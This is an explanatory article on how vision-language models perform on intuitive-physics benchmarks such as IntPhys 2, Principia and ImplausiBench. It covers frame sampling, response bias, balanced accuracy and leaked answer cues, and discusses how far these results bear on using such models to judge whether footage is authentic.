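# Intuitive physics failures in vision-language models and their use as judges of whether footage is real

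## What the models are asked, and how the scores are read

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images or video frames together with text and answers in text. Examples include Google's Gemini, OpenAI's recent GPT models and the open Qwen-VL family. A user can give such a model a clip and ask what happens in it, or whether those events are possible. Judging whether they are possible takes intuitive physics, people's everyday expectations that objects persist when out of sight, stay solid, fall when nothing holds them up and cast shadows.

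A plausibility judgement is a verdict on whether what a clip shows, such as a ball stopping in mid-air as it falls from a table, could happen under ordinary physics. An authenticity judgement is a verdict on whether a camera recorded the footage and nobody altered it. Most studies of intuitive physics concern plausibility, while journalists and courts usually want to know about authenticity.

### Plausible is not the same as authentic

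Every combination of the two verdicts can occur:

| | Looks lawful | Looks impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Filmed and unaltered | A dropped ball falls and bounces | A ball hovers on a jet of air from a nozzle outside the picture |
| Generated or altered | A generated ball falls and bounces at the right rate | A generated ball halts halfway down |

An event that looks physically impossible is a reason to suspect that a clip is fake, though some real footage looks impossible too. Plausible physics is very weak evidence that a clip is real, because a good generator can produce it.

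Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Physion-Eval*, a collection of generated videos in which experts marked physical errors, draw the same line. They call the judgement of physical realism "origin-agnostic": a synthetic video may be realistic, and real footage may look impossible after someone reverses it, so that water turns back into ice. (On the definition used here, the reversed clip also fails on authenticity, since someone altered it. The ball on the air jet does not.)

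The wording of the question determines which judgement a study measures. Zhang and colleagues had models label the behaviour in a video as realistic or unrealistic, with attention to motion and interactions. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) gave models 16 frames and required a "real/fake" verdict made without metadata, filename or watermark. The prompt does not mention physics, so a model could reach its verdict from skin texture or garbled lettering. Some wordings combine physical plausibility with authenticity. In *TRAVL*, Motamed, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models whether the events in a video "appear to be real, following physics principles", or are implausible.

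"Fake" also covers more than AI output. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum where people debate whether images and videos are genuine, uses an extra label for human-made content that is not authentic, such as Photoshop work, visual effects and game footage. A model that correctly finds that a clip is not AI-generated has therefore not shown that the clip is authentic.

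### From video to answer

A vision-language model does not receive the video as a viewer does. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molmo2*, the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describe the usual path:

1. Software picks still frames from the video. Molmo2 takes two per second, normally up to 128 in all. From a longer video it takes 128 evenly spaced frames, and it always keeps the last one.
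2. A vision encoder, the part of the model that turns pixels into numerical features, divides each frame into a grid of small squares called patches and produces a list of numbers for each patch. Motamed and colleagues give two common grids: 16 by 16, or 256 patches, for the encoder CLIP, and 27 by 27, or 729 patches, for SigLIP.
3. A small network called the connector merges neighbouring patches and projects the result, which means that it converts the numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The converted pieces are visual tokens.
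4. The language model takes in the visual tokens together with the user's question and produces the answer as text.

Whatever the model has learned about falling objects consists of patterns from its training. No step in this path computes the ball's height or speed and checks it against a law of motion.

Models lose information as they process video. Motamed and colleagues point out that many models encode each frame separately, so the encoder captures no movement and later parts of the model have to infer it from still images. Merging patches saves computation but, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of video models, can erase small objects and short events. A ball across a room, for example, may fill only a patch or two.

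The largest loss usually comes at the first step. Suppose that a model gets eight frames spread evenly over the ten-second clip. The frames are then about 1.25 seconds apart. The time an object takes to fall from rest through a height *h*, ignoring air resistance, is

t = √(2h/g),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For a fall of 1 metre this gives about 0.45 seconds. The whole fall fits into the gap between two frames with room to spare, and the chance that even one frame lands inside it is 0.45 divided by 1.25, or 36%. At one frame per second the chance is 45%, and at two per second it is 90%. None of these rates ever yields two frames of the same fall, which is the least one would need to see the ball move. An ordinary camera at 30 frames per second records 13 or 14.

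A ball that hangs in the air for the rest of the clip is easier to detect, because it appears at the same height in frame after frame. Two such frames would not quite be enough, because a ball tossed upward could rise 1.9 metres and be back at the same height 1.25 seconds later. If the ball pauses for only half a second and then drops, the pause will probably fall between two of the eight frames. At most one frame will show it, and a single still of a paused ball looks much like a still of a falling one.

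Models are normally given only a sparse sample of a video's frames. *VideoNet* (2026), a study of action recognition, used the recommended setting for each model: one frame per second for Gemini and GPT models, two for Qwen3-VL, and at most 48 evenly spaced frames for InternVL3.5. Google's developer guide for Gemini, *Video understanding*, gives one frame per second as the default and warns that fast action may lose detail.

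Developers can get around this by setting a higher frame rate, which uses more tokens. Since September 2026, some Gemini models have also had an "agentic" mode. Doshi and Lučić (2026), in *Introducing agentic video understanding with Gemini*, write that it lets the model choose which moments to load and at what rate. *LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) presents an open model that can use the compression data inside a video file to concentrate its tokens where the picture changes most, although its developers still prefer ordinary frames for questions about small details or the exact path of an object. A wrong verdict on a fast event may still only mean that no frame showed the event, so a failure is evidence about a model's grasp of physics only if the frames contained the information it needed.

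### Violation of expectation

Many tests of plausibility borrow their design from research on infants, who cannot say what they find odd. The method, violation of expectation, compares responses to matched possible and impossible events. *Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* describes a pair much like the clip above, in which a ball either rolls off the edge of a table and hovers or stops just before the edge. The two scenes look alike, but infants tend to look longer at the impossible one. According to *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect*, researchers have observed infants as young as two months looking longer at a ball that falls through a table.

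A session has a simple structure. In *Exploring individual differences in infants’ looking preferences for impossible events*, infants first watched a familiarisation scene twice, then one possible and one impossible ending. Each ending finished on a ten-second frozen picture, during which the researchers measured how long the infant looked at the screen. (Thirty to sixty seconds is more usual, but these infants were at home on Zoom and easily distracted.)

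Researchers still disagree about what longer looking means. Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, compared six-month-olds' reactions to a plainly new object and to one that the experimenters had secretly switched. The infants looked longer in both cases, so looking time could not distinguish a violated expectation from novelty alone. Social looking, another measure, did distinguish them.

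Tests of AI models have the same problem. If the impossible clips differ from the possible ones in colour, length or camera angle, a model can sort them without using any physics. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), a set of videos made with a game engine, addresses this by grouping scenes in fours. In one group, a silver ball rolls down a path that is either clear or blocked by a brick obstacle, and the ball either changes course or rolls straight on. It can change course at the obstacle or roll straight along the clear path, but it cannot roll through the obstacle or swerve on the clear path. Each outcome therefore appears once as possible and once as impossible, so neither the obstacle nor the ball's course alone gives the answer away. Every clip is computer-made, so none is authentic, but half are plausible. Bordes and colleagues told the models that the videos came from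 a simulator and told them to judge only the events.

Looking time has no direct equivalent in a model. For systems that predict video, researchers use prediction error. They show the model part of a clip, have it predict the next part, and measure how far the prediction is from what follows. A larger error counts as more "surprise". This measure assumes that a model that understands physics will find possible clips easier to predict (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*). But the extra error may come from an irrelevant part of the picture, so *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures it only where and when the violation becomes visible. With vision-language models, researchers generally ask the question in words and score the reply.

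### Reading the scores

A score means little without its chance level, the score that guessing would earn on average. Chance is 50% with two possible answers, 33% with three and 20% with five. On a two-answer test with 100 independent clips, the standard error of a guesser's score is 5 percentage points, so a guesser could plausibly score 56% by luck. With 1,000 clips, the standard error falls to about 1.6 points, and a guesser would be very unlikely to score 56%.

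Response bias, a tendency to give one answer whatever the clip shows, is harder to spot. On a test with 900 real clips and 100 impossible ones, a model that always answers "plausible" scores 90%, even though its answers don't distinguish real clips from impossible ones. Vision-language models often do default to "plausible".

Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on each class:

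balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of possible clips called possible + share of impossible clips called impossible).

A model that always answers "plausible" gets 100% on plausible clips and 0% on impossible ones, for a balanced accuracy of 50%. A model that always answers "impossible" also gets 50%, as does one that guesses at random, on average. Readers therefore need the accuracy for each class to tell which answer a model favors.

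Some studies report Youden's *J*, which is the share of impossible clips that a model calls impossible minus the share of possible clips that it wrongly calls impossible. *J* is 0 for a model that gives every clip the same answer and 1 for a perfect judge. A model that flags 40% of impossible clips and 20% of possible ones has a *J* of 0.2 and a balanced accuracy of 60%. Zhang and colleagues ask models about physical realism but use *J* to measure how well the answers separate generated videos from filmed ones, so a model loses credit for rightly calling a generated clip realistic when it obeys physics.

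Another approach is to design the test to remove the bias. A two-alternative test shows a correct and a wrong version together and asks which is correct. *Where Did the Light Come From?* (Morita, Kitada and colleagues, 2026) does this with photographs in which an object's shadow falls the right way or the wrong way. Each pair appears twice, with the correct picture once on the left and once on the right, so a model that always picks the left one scores exactly 50%. If a model does badly on single pictures and well on pairs, it can detect the difference but chooses one answer too often when judging single pictures. If it is at chance on both, its answers show no sign that it detects the difference.

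Scoring by group is stricter. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026), each scene has two possible and two impossible clips, and it counts as correct only if both possible clips receive higher plausibility scores than both impossible ones. Random scores would meet this condition one time in six, so 40% would be well above chance here but below the 50% expected by chance on an ordinary yes-or-no test.

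The wording of a multiple-choice question can also leak the answer. In a blind test, the model answers without seeing the image or video, and a score clearly above chance means the text contains clues. Suppose every clip in a test is impossible, and each question offers one description that obeys physics and four that break it. A model that has never seen the clip can discard the first and raise its chance of guessing correctly from 20% to 25%, without any other hint. For their own benchmark, Motamed and colleagues wrote seven options per question (three plausible, three implausible and "None of the above"), so chance is 14.3%. They gave the questions to language models without the videos and rewrote the options where the models did well by exploiting the wording.

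Someone who checks footage for a newsroom usually has one clip and no matched clip to compare it with. A model's good score on pairs does not show how often it will be right about a single clip. The checker needs the model's accuracy on each of the two classes in single-clip tests, and those tests should ask about authenticity if that is what the checker wants to know. Even these accuracies are not enough to work out the probability that a clip is fake given the model's verdict, because that also depends on how common fakes are among the clips that come in.

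## Tests with computer-rendered video

Researchers often render their test scenes with a game engine or a physics simulator because they can't film impossible events, such as a ball rolling through a brick. An editor can fake such an event in real footage, but the edit may leave traces in the lighting or picture quality, and a model might react to those traces instead of the event. With rendered video, researchers run the same scene twice and change one thing, such as whether the ball stops at the brick. They know the right answer because they created the violation themselves.

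The possible and impossible clips in *IntPhys* (2018), the predecessor of IntPhys 2, are matched pixel by pixel. Its designers also stored every frame as a separate image. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) points out that this keeps compression artifacts out of the comparison. In *Principia*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) rejected AI-generated clips for their own test, although these would be cheaper, because generated clips that break physics often contain other visual faults.

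### GRASP, an early test

In *GRASP* (2023), Jassim, Holubar and colleagues used this method on vision-language models. They built 16 tests of eight principles in the game engine Unity, each with 128 plausible and 128 implausible clips. The models, early open systems such as Video-LLaMA, scored 50% or less. Some fell below 50% because replies that did not begin with "yes" or "no" counted as wrong. People scored about 80%. One test lowered their score because they did not notice a ball bouncing off at the wrong angle.

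The result is weak evidence about the models' grasp of physics, because they had already failed an easier test. When Jassim and colleagues asked which of four directions a ball was rolling in, the best model was right 26.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing. A model that cannot detect a ball's direction has no basis for judging whether its motion is plausible. GPT-4, which was given written descriptions of the events instead of the clips, judged 75% of them correctly.

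### IntPhys 2

IntPhys 2, which Bordes and colleagues at Meta released in June 2025, covers four principles:

- Permanence: an object does not vanish or appear while it is out of sight.
- Immutability: it keeps its shape and texture.
- Spatio-temporal continuity: it moves along an unbroken path.
- Solidity: it does not pass through other objects.

Every scene hides something for a while. In the fixed-camera scenes, a cup turns, a hot-air balloon rises or a cloth lifts in front of the object. In the moving-camera scenes, the camera looks away from a box and back, or passes behind a wall. In many scenes, a viewer only has to compare what was there before and after to spot the change. The change lasts, so even a sparse sample of frames should usually contain it.

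The clips last about ten seconds and come in the sets of four described earlier. The main set has 1,012 clips in three grades of difficulty, from coloured cubes on a tiled floor to suitcases in cluttered surroundings. Another 344, all with a moving camera and realistic objects, form a held-out set whose answers Meta keeps private. Bordes and colleagues tested vision-language models by asking them about one clip at a time, and predictive video models by measuring prediction error:

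| | Main set (%) | Held-out set (%) | Original IntPhys (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vision-language models* | | | |
| GPT-4o | 53.75 | 53.19 | – |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 52.27 | 49.12 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 52.27 | 52.10 | 55.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.63 | 56.10 | 56.39 |
| *Predictive video models* | | | |
| VideoMAEv2 | 53.75 | 53.49 | 59.40 |
| Cosmos-4B | 49.41 | 48.84 | 85.42 |
| V-JEPA | 53.75 | 54.65 | 98.30 |
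| V-JEPA 2 | 57.51 | 56.40 | 87.22 |
| People | 96.44 | 92.44 | – |

Chance is 50%, and most of the models score close to it. The main-set scores are also inflated, because each is the best of a dozen or so runs with different settings. The best of twelve independent random guessers would average about 52.6% on 1,012 clips, slightly above the scores of Qwen2.5-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. On the held-out set, each model had only one run, with the settings that had worked best before. Random guessing on that set has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so the 56% scored by Gemini 2.5 Flash and V-JEPA 2 is probably better than chance, but not by much.

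For the human scores, three people rated each clip from 1 to 4, and the majority decided. They had first watched ten plausible clips to get used to the simulator, and each saw all four clips of a scene, so they could compare nearly identical clips. The models had no memory of earlier clips. This difference may explain some of the gap between the human and model scores, but it seems unlikely to explain 40 points.

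Camera movement made the task slightly harder for people. On immutability, for example, their score fell from 97% with a fixed camera to 90% with a moving one. The models showed no consistent pattern, and the scores for single principles are based on few clips. V-JEPA 2 scored 75% on continuity with a moving camera but only 46% on solidity with a fixed one.

Details that should not matter changed the models' answers. Bordes and colleagues rendered a few simple scenes three times, with differences as small as the drift of a cloud, and found that models could answer differently each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when it had to answer "yes" or "no" than 1 or 0. Most models got worse with more frames, so a shortage of frames does not explain the low scores.

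The predictive models scored much lower than on the original IntPhys, with V-JEPA falling from 98% to 54%. Bordes and colleagues suspect that memory is the problem, because objects stay hidden for longer in the new clips and the models process only 16 to 32 frames at a time. Alternatively, the old scores may have measured something other than physics. An object that teleports also produces an unusual pattern of motion on the screen, which a model could detect without having learned that objects persist.

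Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, tested V-JEPA on flipped and reversed clips. Mirroring a clip left to right leaves the physics intact. Turning it upside down or playing it backwards keeps the same general kind of motion but breaks the physics wherever gravity or momentum is involved. On GRASP's clips, V-JEPA responded as a model with some grasp of gravity should, with its measured surprise rising for upside-down and backward clips but not for mirrored ones. On the IntPhys clips, its surprise rose for the mirrored ones instead. Its near-perfect score on IntPhys is therefore weak evidence that it understood the scenes.

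All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so 56% is not an estimate for a current model. Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard* for physical reasoning accepts new entries and scores them on the 344 held-out clips. Most later papers use the main set instead and score it in different ways. *PhysMRV* (2026) reports balanced accuracy. *From Priors to Perception* (2026) gives models 16 frames of each clip and reports plain accuracy and the gap between the two classes. *PhiZero* (2026) counts how often its model gives the physically possible clip in a matched pair the higher likelihood, which is easier than judging a single clip.

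### Minimal video pairs

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applied matching to a much wider range of questions. Its benchmark, MVP, contains about 55,000 multiple-choice questions. Each is paired with an identically worded question about a nearly identical clip that has the opposite answer, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Only some of the clips are rendered, since the nine sources include first-person recordings and robot footage as well as intuitive-physics clips from cognitive science.

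Suppose the question is whether a cup moves left or right, and it moves left in one clip of a pair and right in the other. A model that always answers "left" gets half of the single clips right but none of the pairs. Random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. On MVP, people scored 92.9% and the best open model in June 2025 scored 40.2%. If that model's errors on the two clips of a pair were independent, 40.2% would correspond to about 63% on single clips. Meta's leaderboard uses a subset of about 5,000 questions, so its MVP scores are not quite comparable with these. The benchmark is still in use. In November 2026, Kim, Kim and Choi tested their models on it and ten others (*V-JEPA-LM*, 2026).

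Accuracy can drop considerably when a system must get both trials of a matched pair right. *PhysMind* (2026) reports results on Physion++, a simulated benchmark where the task is to predict whether two objects will touch. In each pair, the objects are in the same places when the part to be predicted begins, but a hidden property such as friction differs, and so does the outcome. The best system, which converts the video into an executable model of the scene, was right on 59.64% of single trials but only 27.09% of pairs. These figures imply that it gave both trials the same answer in about 65% of pairs. GPT-5.5 got both trials right in 22.4% of pairs, about half a percentage point below random guessing.

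In 2026 the AI company Reka built a stricter test of plausibility, *PhysicalRealismBench*. It has 250 pairs of rendered clips that differ only in one violation, such as an object that vanishes, hovers or starts to move for no reason. For each of five physical laws, the model has to say whether the clip breaks it and, if so, which object breaks it and in which frames. The main score is F1, which combines the share of reported violations that are correct with the share of actual violations that the model reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 39.5%.

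An F1 of 39.5% is not below chance on this test, although 39.5% accuracy would be on a yes-or-no test. Each clip breaks at most one of the five laws, so a model that reported every law as broken in every paired clip would have an F1 of only about 18%, even if it did not have to name objects or frames. Still, a score of 39.5% means many errors on clean scenes with a single fault.

Reka also found a cause unrelated to physics. Its researchers printed a random number on each frame and asked a model to list the numbers. The model reported 80 to 100% of them when given a video, and all of them when given the same frames as separate pictures. When the numbers were consecutive, it reported all of them from the video too, presumably by filling in the ones it had not seen.

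### Principia and the two blocks

Most violations in the tests so far are ones a small child could notice. Thozhiyoor and colleagues test a subtler kind, in which two objects in the same clip move inconsistently with each other.

Consider two blocks of the same material, one of 100 grams and one of 400, on two inclines with the same angle θ. Gravity pulls each block down the slope with a force of *mg* sin θ, where *m* is its mass. The block presses on the slope with a force of *mg* cos θ. Friction is that force times a coefficient μ, which depends on the two surfaces, so it holds the block back with μ*mg* cos θ. Subtracting friction from the pull and dividing by *m* gives the acceleration:

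a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

The mass cancels out, so with an angle of 30 degrees and a μ of 0.2, both blocks accelerate at 3.2 metres per second squared and cover 1 metre in 0.79 seconds. If they start together from the same height, they must arrive at the same time.

Because the two blocks should arrive together, a viewer can spot an error without knowing μ, the angle, the scale of the scene or the frame rate. With only one block, an arrival after 0.7 or 0.9 seconds could also be correct, since nobody can read μ off a picture.

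Thozhiyoor and colleagues rendered correct and incorrect clips for eight such phenomena and showed them to four vision-language models. The prompt for the blocks told the model to check the sliding physics, added that both blocks were of the same material, and required a verdict of PASS or FAIL with a brief reason. It did not mention mass or arrival times. The table gives the percentage of clips on which each model's verdict was right:

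| Correct behaviour | Gemini-3-Flash | Gemini-3.1-Pro | Qwen-4B | Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical balls bounce back to the same fraction of their drop height | 59.4 | 43.9 | 58.8 | 46.0 |
| A ball dropped from four times the height falls for twice as long | 64.4 | 48.9 | 58.0 | 55.3 |
| Blocks of different mass slide down together | 84.0 | 49.8 | 64.2 | 46.7 |
| A solid cylinder rolls down faster than a hollow one | 46.5 | 51.7 | 42.7 | 42.7 |
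| A ball launched from higher up lands farther away | 66.5 | 51.7 | 54.7 | 51.7 |
| A ball released from higher up pushes a block farther | 55.6 | 53.6 | 45.0 | 41.1 |
| A heavier weight stretches a spring more | 89.5 | 84.3 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| A longer pendulum swings more slowly | 62.6 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
| Mean | 66.1 | 54.5 | 54.1 | 50.0 |

(The abstract gives the best result as 67%, but the mean in the results table is 66.1%.)

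Without the springs, Gemini-3.1-Pro's mean is 50.2%. The springs are also the easiest case to judge from a single frame, which shows which spring has stretched more once the weights have stopped moving. Too few frames could explain the results on the other cases, since at Gemini's default of one frame per second, the whole slide in the example above could fall between two frames.

Two results count against that explanation. Gemini-3-Flash judged 84% of the sliding clips correctly, so at least one model apparently received enough information to judge them. In the clips where a ball pushes a block, the distances remain visible after the blocks stop, yet both Gemini models scored close to 50%.

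Response bias may explain some of the scores. Thozhiyoor and colleagues report overall accuracy but not accuracy for each class. Both Qwen models scored exactly 42.7% on the rolling cylinders, as they would if both had given the same single answer to every clip, though the match could also be a coincidence.

The paper is also inconsistent about which clips the models saw. The main text describes both filmed and rendered clips, while the appendix mentions only rendered ones. All the incorrect clips were rendered, so if some of the correct ones were filmed, a model could have recognised those by their look.

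Thozhiyoor and colleagues report no test of people on these clips, whereas human scores on IntPhys 2 and MVP show that those tasks are feasible. People might do badly here. Plenty of adults believe that heavier things slide faster, and few could say offhand whether a solid cylinder rolls down a slope faster than a hollow one. Even a viewer who knows the rule has to notice a small difference, since a solid cylinder takes about 87% as long as a thin-walled hollow one. Principia is closer to school mechanics than to the expectations of infants, so a score of 66% on it may be a less serious failure than 56% on IntPhys 2.

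### Is the architecture to blame?

Thozhiyoor and colleagues write that their results suggest "architectural, rather than scale-related, limitations". Their evidence is that the larger model in each model family did worse. Qwen-32B scored 4 points below Qwen-4B, and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 12 points below Gemini-3-Flash.

This is weak support even for the claim about scale, because there are only two comparisons and the Gemini models differ in version as well as size. *WorldBench* (2026), which put physics questions about videos to five models, found a more mixed pattern. Qwen2.5-VL scored 37% with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), 46% with 32 billion and 43% with 72 billion, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall, larger models are not reliably better or worse at this.

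There is less evidence for the claim that the models' architecture is at fault. Showing this would require changing the architecture while keeping everything else constant, or keeping the architecture and showing that no other change helps. Principia does neither, so the training data could equally be responsible.

Kim and colleagues ran the right kind of comparison, but on a different task. They asked models whether one copy of a clip ran faster than another, slower, or at the same speed, so chance accuracy was 33.3%. A model with a V-JEPA encoder and ordinary training data scored 33.7%. After they added examples in which only a change such as speed or direction determined the answer, the same design scored 92.8%, so the design was capable of the task. High accuracy on this task also depended on the encoder. With SigLIP, which processes each frame separately, the same extra examples gave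 only 34.8% at that stage of training and 55.7% at the end, when the V-JEPA version had reached 98.7%.

### From rendered scenes to ordinary footage

Jassim and colleagues raise the possibility that models do badly on rendered clips because they learned mostly from real video. A model might know that a cup stays on a table but fail to apply this to a grey cylinder on a grey plane. Reka's experience supports this explanation. In its early scenes, models described objects resting on a plain, untextured floor as floating, and Reka had to add realistic materials before it could use the clips. Low scores on rendered scenes may therefore understate what a model can do with a phone video. IntPhys 2 reduces the problem by using more realistic scenes than GRASP, but it still lists its reliance on synthetic scenes as a limitation.

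High scores on these tests would not reliably predict performance on real footage either. The rendered scenes are tidy, the objects are mostly rigid, and the camera is steady or moves smoothly. Principia leaves out liquids and soft bodies, and IntPhys 2 covers only four principles. Newsrooms are more likely to need to check footage of a flood, a crowd or an explosion, filmed by someone who is running.

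Half of the clips in IntPhys 2 show an impossible event, while hardly any ordinary footage does. A model that labeled 10% of possible clips impossible could still do well on a balanced test, but it would wrongly flag a tenth of a day's genuine uploads.

The violations also don't closely resemble the faults of AI-generated video. A researcher who edits a simulation usually breaks one rule at one moment and leaves everything else intact. Thozhiyoor and colleagues found that video generators add objects, lose them or deform them badly, sometimes in clips where the motion is also wrong. Such clips give a model more chances to notice that something is off, but we can't tell from its score on rendered clips how many of these faults it would notice.

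## Tests with filmed and AI-generated video

Researchers can use AI-generated clips to test models on the kinds of faults people see online, but they give up some control. The clips do not come with labels for the physical laws they break, so people have to watch each one to find the fault.

### ImplausiBench

Motamed and colleagues built the ImplausiBench benchmark from 150 real clips of everyday scenes such as cooking, sports and traffic. For each clip, they gave a generator such as Pika, Runway or Kling the first frame and a caption, and repeated this until the result contained a clear violation of physics. In these generated clips, objects levitate, teleport, deform or pass through solids, and containers fill themselves. The real and generated clips in each pair start from the same frame and share one question with seven options, so the right option depends on which clip the model has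 watched.

The models did not see the options, however. They answered an open question about whether the events looked real or implausible, and why. Human annotators then watched each clip and judged whether the answer described it correctly. GPT-4o also graded the answers by matching each to one of the seven options, without seeing the clip or knowing which option was right. It had instructions to be strict and often chose "None of the above" when an answer left out a detail, so its grades are lower. The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader counted as correct:

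| | Human grading, implausible clips | Human grading, real clips | GPT-4o grading, implausible clips | GPT-4o grading, real clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.3 | 100.0 | 29.3 | 78.0 |
| GPT-4o | 32.7 | 84.7 | 21.3 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 18.7 | 96.7 | 12.0 | 74.7 |
| InternVideo2.5 | 12.7 | 92.7 | 4.7 | 76.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 3.3 | 98.7 | 2.7 | 62.7 |
| Video-ChatGPT | 0.0 | 72.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 |

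High scores on real clips mean little by themselves, because a model that calls every clip plausible would also do very well on them. LLaVA-NeXT nearly did that, scoring 98.7% on real clips and 3.3% on implausible ones. The implausible clips are also harder, because a model has to name the right violation, while on a real clip it only has to describe normal events.

The two human-graded scores average 51% for LLaVA-NeXT, 59% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model that always answers "plausible" would score 50%, so Gemini did detect violations. It raised no false alarms on 150 real clips, though with that many clips its true false-alarm rate could still be about 2%. But it missed or misdescribed 59% of the violations that the annotators considered clear.

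A model can also give a correct verdict with a wrong explanation. In tests by Motamed and colleagues, LLaVA-NeXT labeled 10% of the implausible clips correctly, but its explanation was right for only 3.3%.

### Clues in the wording

The earlier benchmark *Impossible Videos* (Bai, Ci and Shou, 2025) contains 902 generated clips of events that could not happen, such as a cookie that grows or a glass that gets no fuller as someone pours milk into it. Most came from prompts that asked a generator for an impossible event. The clips break physical, biological, social and geographical rules, the last with scenes such as snow falling in Singapore. Models see five options for each question. Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write the wrong options and told it to match the correct one in length and style and to mention objects visible in the clip.

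The wording of the questions and options still contained clues to the answers. Motamed and colleagues gave the physics questions to GPT-4o without the videos, and it chose the right option 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. The small language model Qwen2.5-7B reached 46%. A guesser who ruled out the option that says nothing impossible happens would score only 25%, so most of the advantage must come from other features of the text. A likely source is that the correct option is based on a person's description of the clip, while a language model invented the others.

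GPT-4o scored 76.7% on the physics questions in Bai and colleagues' own test when it was given the video. The model could therefore get two-thirds of that score without seeing the video, although the two teams may have set it up differently.

ImplausiBench's answers are much harder to guess without seeing the video. GPT-4o, tested that way, scored 22% on the implausible clips and 21.3% on the plausible ones, against a chance level of 14.3%. The questions still give away a little. Both clips in a pair share one question, so two of its seven options are correct for one clip or the other. Random guessing would pick one of those two 28.6% of the time, but GPT-4o did so 43.3% of the time. This cannot have raised the human-graded scores, because the models answered without seeing any options.

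Bai and colleagues also asked, without giving options, what made the video "impossible or unusual in the real world". GPT-4o graded how closely each answer matched a person's explanation. On physics clips, LLaVA-NeXT fell from 82.8% with options to 37.7% without them, and GPT-4o fell from 76.7% to 58.2%. People scored 94.0% with options and 82.7% without them on samples of 100 questions covering all four kinds of rule. Scores in the two formats are not strictly comparable because an open answer can earn partial credit, but LLaVA-NeXT's score fell far more than people's did.

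Even the open question tells the model that something is wrong. *FADE* (2026) points out that researchers have hardly explored whether models can find, locate and explain an anomaly without such guidance in the prompt. Newsrooms need models that can do this because they don't know in advance whether a clip contains an anomaly.

The models also had more trouble when they had to compare frames. Bai and colleagues sorted the clips into those a viewer can recognise as impossible from the scene itself and those that require following a change over time. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 90.6% for the first group and 75.6% for the second. On open-ended questions, it scored 75.2% and 59.1%.

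### The default to "plausible"

If a model calls an impossible clip plausible, it may be unable to see the fault, or it may see something odd and assume that the footage is real anyway. Wang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *PhyDetEx*, tried to separate these explanations before training a detector of their own. They took the 535 physics clips from Impossible Videos and the 650 real clips that came with them, and asked models whether the motion "adheres to the real world". They used three versions of the prompt:

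- The first gave no information about where the video came from.
- The second added that the video may be generated by artificial intelligence.
- The third stated that it is generated by artificial intelligence, which was false for the real clips.

Each cell below gives the accuracy on impossible clips, then on real clips. The balanced accuracy, calculated from those two, follows in brackets. All figures are percentages.

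| | No information | May be AI-generated | Is AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5 8B | 52.3 / 76.9 (64.6) | 69.3 / 74.8 (72.1) | 87.3 / 48.3 (67.8) |
| InternVL2.5 26B | 65.2 / 78.0 (71.6) | 81.9 / 60.2 (71.0) | 90.5 / 51.5 (71.0) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 53.1 / 73.8 (63.5) | 62.4 / 71.8 (67.1) | 64.9 / 69.8 (67.4) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 46.0 / 94.6 (70.3) | 52.5 / 86.9 (69.7) | 60.7 / 82.5 (71.6) |
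| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 51.2 / 88.5 (69.8) | 49.7 / 89.1 (69.4) | 56.1 / 87.1 (71.6) |

(For the 7B and 32B Qwen models, the paper's main results table gives other figures for the prompt without information. Those for the 7B model match the last column here.)

Every model flagged more clips, both real and impossible, when the prompt stated that the video was generated, though the largest Qwen model barely changed. The share of impossible clips that InternVL2.5 8B caught rose from about half to 87%, but the share of real clips it rejected also rose, to more than half.

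Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent understanding of physics but fail to apply it because they presume that a video is real. The results support the claim about presumption better than the one about understanding. For the three largest models, balanced accuracy changed by less than two points, so changing the prompt made them less likely to accept a clip as real, but not noticeably better at telling the two kinds of clip apart. The two smaller models improved by three to four points between the first and last prompts.

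Most of the models also gave better explanations, as graded by another language model. Part of this improvement may come from the models reporting violations more often, because an explanation can match the annotator's account of a violation only if the model reports one.

Another flaw, which ImplausiBench shares, is that every impossible clip in this test is generated and every possible one is real. Krojer and colleagues warn that superficial visual cues inflate scores on video benchmarks, and the look of generated footage could be one. A model that relied on it would still struggle to name the violation, which ImplausiBench's human graders required.

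Wang and colleagues therefore built a test of their own, with 250 implausible and 250 plausible clips. The plausible half mixes 148 real clips with 102 generated ones that contain no visible violation. The implausible clips come from ordinary prompts that a generator got wrong, which is closer to what people find online than a cookie someone asked to grow. All eleven untrained models they tested did better on plausible clips than on implausible ones. Some examples:

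| | Implausible clips (%) | Plausible clips (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 36.8 | 94.0 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 51.6 | 93.6 | 72.6 |
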